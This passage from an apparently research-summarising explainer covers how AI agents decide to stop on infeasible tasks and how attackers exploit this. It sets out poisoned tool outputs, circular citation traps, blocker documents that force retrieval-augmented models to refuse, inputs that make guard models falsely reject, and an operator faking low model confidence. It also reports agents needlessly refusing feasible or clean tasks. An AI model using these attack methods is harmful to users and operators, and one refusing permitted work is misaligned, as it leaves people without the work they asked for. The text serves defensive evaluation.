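Wrong labels can also make a bad agent look good. The lowest rate of carrying on, 2.6%, came from a pair of models, with Qwen3.5-122B planning the work and GPT-OSS-120B carrying it out. If 5.3% of the 1,036 tasks labelled infeasible are actually feasible, a perfect agent would carry on in about 55 of them. The pair carried on in only 28, so it must have rejected at least about 27 feasible tasks. Cheng and colleagues ran their paired systems only on tasks labelled infeasible, so we don't know how many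 other feasible tasks the pair would reject. A system that always stopped would have got the best possible score on this test, 0%.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the models correctly completed between 223 and 678 of the infeasible tasks, and they suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. Of the 100 such cases they examined, 91 contained an answer but no call to any of the required tools, which is consistent with memorisation. But the totals can't be right as described, because for every model and benchmark, the number of "completed" tasks exactly matches the number on which the model failed to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash supposedly completed 106 of 107 customer-service tasks without the critical tools, although it completed only 17% of the original tasks with every tool available. The table most likely counts every run in which the model continued, whether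 or not it succeeded.

Labels on feasible tasks can be wrong too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the automatic checker rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One task asked the agent to show the battery percentage on a simulated computer that had no battery. The right response was to report the problem, but the benchmark treated the task as feasible.

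In a paired test, one wrong label invalidates the whole pair. If 5% of the labels on each side are wrong, a perfect agent can get only about 90% of pairs right. The reviewers of AgentAbstain found flaws in 4 of 140 pairs, so wrong labels explain very little of the gap between 59.5% and a perfect score. But some of its labels rest on convention. A company might well want its agent to delete a folder when a user clearly asks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real policies may differ from their labels.

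### How soon agents stop

An agent that eventually abstains may still have wasted a lot of work. In FeasiGen, runs that carried on until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as runs that stopped. GPT-5.5 averaged 6,000 tokens when it carried on and 1,300 when it stopped.

According to Liu and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering benchmarks so that some tasks are infeasible, then measures whether agents stop and how quickly. Some of the infeasible tasks have instructions that are unclear or rest on a false premise. In others, the item to buy or something else the task depends on is missing from the environment. Chen and colleagues report that the paper also tests rules for when to stop, based on the agent's context.

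AgentAbstain offers a partial comparison. When agents successfully abstained after discovering a problem midway through a task, they made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls before stopping, depending on the model. They stopped quickly, but the average excludes agents that never stopped.

An agent that gives up at the first error message saves tokens but misses any workaround, and one that refuses before looking at anything stops soonest. Stopping time is therefore meaningful only alongside the agent's results on feasible tasks, and it should be measured from when the decisive evidence becomes available.

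### A protocol for testing your own agent

The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026, and changing only the agent program changed scores by up to 12 points. A builder therefore needs results for the exact combination of model, prompt and tools they plan to deploy.

1. **Start from real tasks.** Take requests that the agent already handles, and confirm that each one can be completed in the test environment.
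2. **Make one change per pair.** Cover the blockers that occur in practice, including some that appear only after the agent starts work. Where company policy decides whether to act, use the policy for the label.
3. **Try to beat the blocked version.** If a person or a strong model finds a workaround, the task isn't blocked.
4. **Record every attempted call as well as the final reply.** Sort the blocked runs into the four outcomes in the table above, and note separately what the model did and what the surrounding software did.
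5. **Run each task at least three times.** In AgentAbstain, GPT-5.5 got different results on 19.8% of pairs across three runs, and Kimi K2.5 on 33.1%.
6. **Use enough pairs.** At a paired accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points with 30 pairs, 10 with 100 and 6 with 263. Rare failures need more. An outcome that occurs in 2.6% of blocked runs has a 45% chance of not appearing in 30 of them.
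7. **Keep some pairs out of all tuning.** Choose prompts and harnesses by their results on both versions, then test the winner and the original on the pairs held back. Compare completed feasible tasks as well as needless refusals.
8. **Read the failures.** Correct any wrong labels, and examine some of the successes too, since a wrong label can also produce a pass. Then weight the results by how often tasks are blocked in real use and by what each kind of error costs.

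## Inputs designed to fool or trigger the check

The error rates in earlier sections come from natural failures, such as a blurred photograph or a missing record. They are a poor guide to error rates when someone chooses the input, because that person can look for inputs the check gets wrong. If each inadequate input has an independent 10% chance of passing, someone who submits 20 different ones gets at least one through about 88% of the time.

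In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) describe a system that estimates from sensor readings how long a jet engine will last, so that an agent can schedule maintenance. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use, so a check rejects estimates that break this rule by more than a set margin. They proved that the check rejects at most 5% of an untampered engine's readings on average, and measured 2.7%. But the proof assumes that engines in use resemble those used to set the margin, and tampering breaks this assumption. An attacker could make the check reject 96.1% of queries.

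A Mahalanobis detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is, also failed to stop an attacker who adapted to it, missing the attack on 50.4% of readings.

### False evidence from a hostile tool

Agents sometimes believe stale or mistaken records even when nobody is trying to deceive them. An attacker can also write a false record tailored to the agent. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* by altering what tools returned to agents. In one part of the study, agents searched for evidence to judge whether a claim was true, and one, three or five of the ten passages they received were false.

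Five agents built on older models such as GPT-4o gave wrong verdicts 7.9% of the time with no false passages. This rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, not counting cases where the agent abstained. Passages in a neutral news style misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal passages full of citations (42.4%) or passages written as rumours (36.9%), so a check for suspicious wording would miss the most harmful kind. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average with five false passages.

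In the other part, fake research papers cited one another in a circle, so that an agent following the references used up its limited tool calls. The newer models entered the trap in 72.7% of runs on average. The older Llama 3 entered it in only 5.6%, mostly because it hardly used its tools. It retrieved a paper and followed a reference in 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those ended in the trap. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content gives almost no protection against such traps, but their figures are less clear-cut. Among the other four older agents, those that did best and worst against one attack also did best and worst against the other.

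They also ran a preliminary test of two defences, a filter for unnatural text and a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise tool outputs. Both stopped the citation traps completely but were less effective against false passages:

| | False-content attacks that succeeded | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41% | 83% |
| Filter | 22% | 48% |
| Prompt | 14% | 54% |
| Both | 16% | 58% |

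The prompt prevents 27 successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks, but it also stops agents from completing 29 of every 100 clean tasks. Zhan and colleagues attribute these failures to agents rejecting legitimate tool outputs. If a successful attack is 20 times as bad as an uncompleted task, the prompt is worth using only when more than about 5% of tasks are under attack. Loosening the filter's threshold raised the share of clean tasks completed from 48% to 58%.

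Filters that discard suspicious clusters of documents have a similar drawback. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that these filters reduced successful attacks only with a substantial loss of performance on questions that depend on retrieved documents.

Recording where each fact came from (its provenance) lets code ignore sources that have no authority over that fact. This doesn't help when the trusted source is hostile or compromised. *Trust No Tool* (2026) studies tools that behave normally over several calls and become harmful only at the decisive call, so a good track record is weak evidence that the next output is sound.

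### True evidence for a different question

Planted evidence can mislead an agent even if it is entirely true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which film officially won Best Picture. An agent finds an accurate document about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film.

To measure this, the researchers rewrote benchmark questions so that the answer changed, then added true documents about the rewritten question to the search results for the original. They tested three models on four benchmarks, with 100 questions each and three runs per question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for the model Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark. In every combination of model and benchmark, the agent gave the rewritten question's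 answer to some of the original questions, at rates from 5.0% to 36.3%.

The planted documents did not always lower scores. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 43.0% to 52.3% on one benchmark, and in at least one case the model used the neighbouring answer as a clue. On XBench, it opened a planted document in 2 of the 100 runs the researchers examined, compared with 74 for Tongyi.

These documents would pass checks on truthfulness or the source's reputation, so an input check has to test whether a document meets the exact conditions of the question. Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and state what each piece of evidence supports. The model then gave the neighbouring answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%, and its accuracy without planted documents hardly changed (64.3% versus 64.0%). But its accuracy with the planted documents rose only from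 52.0% to 53.7%, so it seems to have made other errors in place of most of those it avoided.

### Content planted to cause a refusal

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. For example, a business could try to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries. This kind of attack is hard to recognise because systems often refuse for ordinary reasons, and a refusal contains no false statement to check.

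Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, studied this in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents the system has looked up. They added one "blocker" document per question without removing any others. Among questions the system had answered before the blocker was added, their main method stopped between 28% and 73% of answers from six small models, depending on the model and set-up. Blockers made for these models stopped at most 13% of answers from larger ones such as GPT-4o.

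Of three small models rated on one trustworthiness benchmark, Llama 2 had the highest safety rating but was the easiest to block, perhaps because a model that readily refuses unsafe requests is easier to push into refusing safe ones.

Shafran and colleagues tested several defences:

- **Filtering unnatural text** separated blockers from ordinary documents with an AUROC of about 95%, but an attacker could try to write more natural blockers.
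- **Rephrasing the question** before the search reduced the success rate to between 2% and 16%. Even without an attack, it cost the system answers to 5% to 14% of questions, though it gained answers to another 6% to 10%.
- **Retrieving ten documents instead of five** reduced the success rate from 66% to 51% for one model and from 39% to 26% for another.
- **Training models to ignore planted instructions** had mixed results on a sample of 20 questions. One method cut the success rate to 20% or less. Another raised it in most set-ups, in one case from 60% to 80%, because these blockers contained no instructions to ignore.

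Later attacks used models' safety training more directly. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planted texts that trigger a model's guardrails and make up less than 0.03% of the document collection. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that filters now catch most of the older attacks. They tested a different attack, which uses documents that make a harmless question look risky to answer, on nine newer models, including GPT-5.2. After filtering, the success rate of this attack was 67% higher in relative terms than the average for the best older attack in each setting. Models from different companies refuse for similar reasons, so a document prepared with one model often worked on another.

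Images can trigger false rejections too. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that slightly altered harmless images made guard models block legitimate requests, and warns that frustrated users may switch the guard off. The study's false rejection rate on unaltered images was at most 0.4%, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the rate was this low because the study had kept only images the guard already accepted.

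### Why a stricter check can be easier to jam

A strict check stops the system whenever something looks wrong, so an attacker can stop it by making something look wrong. The engine check reduced the share of healthy-engine readings on which a hidden attack could succeed from 52.9% to 4.6%, and the share for failing engines from 15.1% to zero. But it sends every rejection to a human planner, so an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can still keep the agent from doing useful work.

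*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) gives a simple formula for the cost:

average cost = cost of the model + share rejected × cost of the fallback.

If running the model costs 1 and a planner's review costs 50, the average cost per reading is about 2.4 when the check rejects 2.7% of readings and about 49 when it rejects 96.1%. The planners would probably run out of time long before the rejection rate got that high.

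Independent sources involve the same trade-off. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a flight has a free seat, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any one source. Sources the attacker doesn't control are always right.

| Rule for acting | Attacker can make the agent act wrongly | Attacker can make the agent stop wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One source confirms | 5% | 5% |
| All three sources confirm | 0.01% | 14% |
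| Two of three confirm | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring all three sources to confirm almost rules out a wrong booking, but it lets an attacker who controls any one source block a correct one. Requiring only two of the three protects against both problems, provided the sources are independent. Three websites that copy the same seat map count as one source. For an irreversible action, the builder may still prefer to require all three and accept that attackers can block more correct actions.

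A hard limit on the rejection rate is not a good solution, because an attacker can use up the allowance (say, 5% of inputs) and inadequate inputs then pass. It is safer to treat a sudden rise in rejections as an alarm and have someone examine a sample of the rejected inputs. This can still miss attacks like those in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), where the system gives an empty answer instead of refusing, so the number of refusals doesn't rise.

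### An operator who feigns uncertainty

The organisation running the system can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to report artificially low confidence for that group, so the system sends them to a slow and demanding review. The model still predicts correctly whether they would repay, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

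The researchers built such models for several tasks. In the loan data, they chose the group of people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The last column shows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy at the operator's target confidence level.

| Task | Chosen group, share of data | Accuracy, before → after | Average calibration error, before → after | Gap at the targeted level |
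|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.9 → 2.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 1.1 → 2.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Age from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 6.7 → 17.3 points | 32.9 points |
| Objects in photographs | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 6.6 → 18.2 points | 58.5 points |

Calibration exposes the trick because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. Suppose 216 of 10,000 applicants belong to the group, and the model gives 60% confidence for them but is right for 94%. This adds only about 0.7 points to the average calibration error. But if the model also gives 60% confidence for 400 other applicants and is right for 60% of them, its accuracy at that confidence level is about 72%, 12 points above the stated 60%. The audit therefore checks each confidence band separately.

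The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known answers and sets the largest gap it will tolerate. The operator commits to a particular model, runs it on the data, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the probabilities came from that model and that no band's gap exceeds the tolerance. Such a proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so the operator can't invent better probabilities and the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

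The audit depends on demanding assumptions. The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group, and detection got worse as the researchers removed them. The model must also have been well calibrated to begin with, because a failed audit doesn't show whether the cause was intent or poor calibration. A strict tolerance will also flag honest operators, because in a band with 100 people and a stated confidence of 60%, chance alone typically moves the observed accuracy by about 5 points.

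A careful operator might also leave less evidence than these models did. In the object task, changing the confidence of 1% of the images can add at most 2 points to the average error, so most of the rise from 6.6 to 18.2 must have come from the retraining's effect on other images. Feigning milder uncertainty also made the gap smaller, but it made the group harder for the operator to separate from everyone else.

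The audit causes no false rejections, but it takes a lot of computing. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person for the loan model, or about an hour for its 9,000 reference cases. For the age model, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or about 18 days for 4,741 photographs.

Passing the audit doesn't show that the rejections are fair. If a lender collects poor data on one group, its model will be genuinely uncertain about them, and the lender can reject them even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The audit also covers only the model's confidence in its answers. If a separate check rejects inputs, the auditor needs a reference set of inputs independently labeled as adequate or inadequate, including enough from the people the operator might want to exclude.
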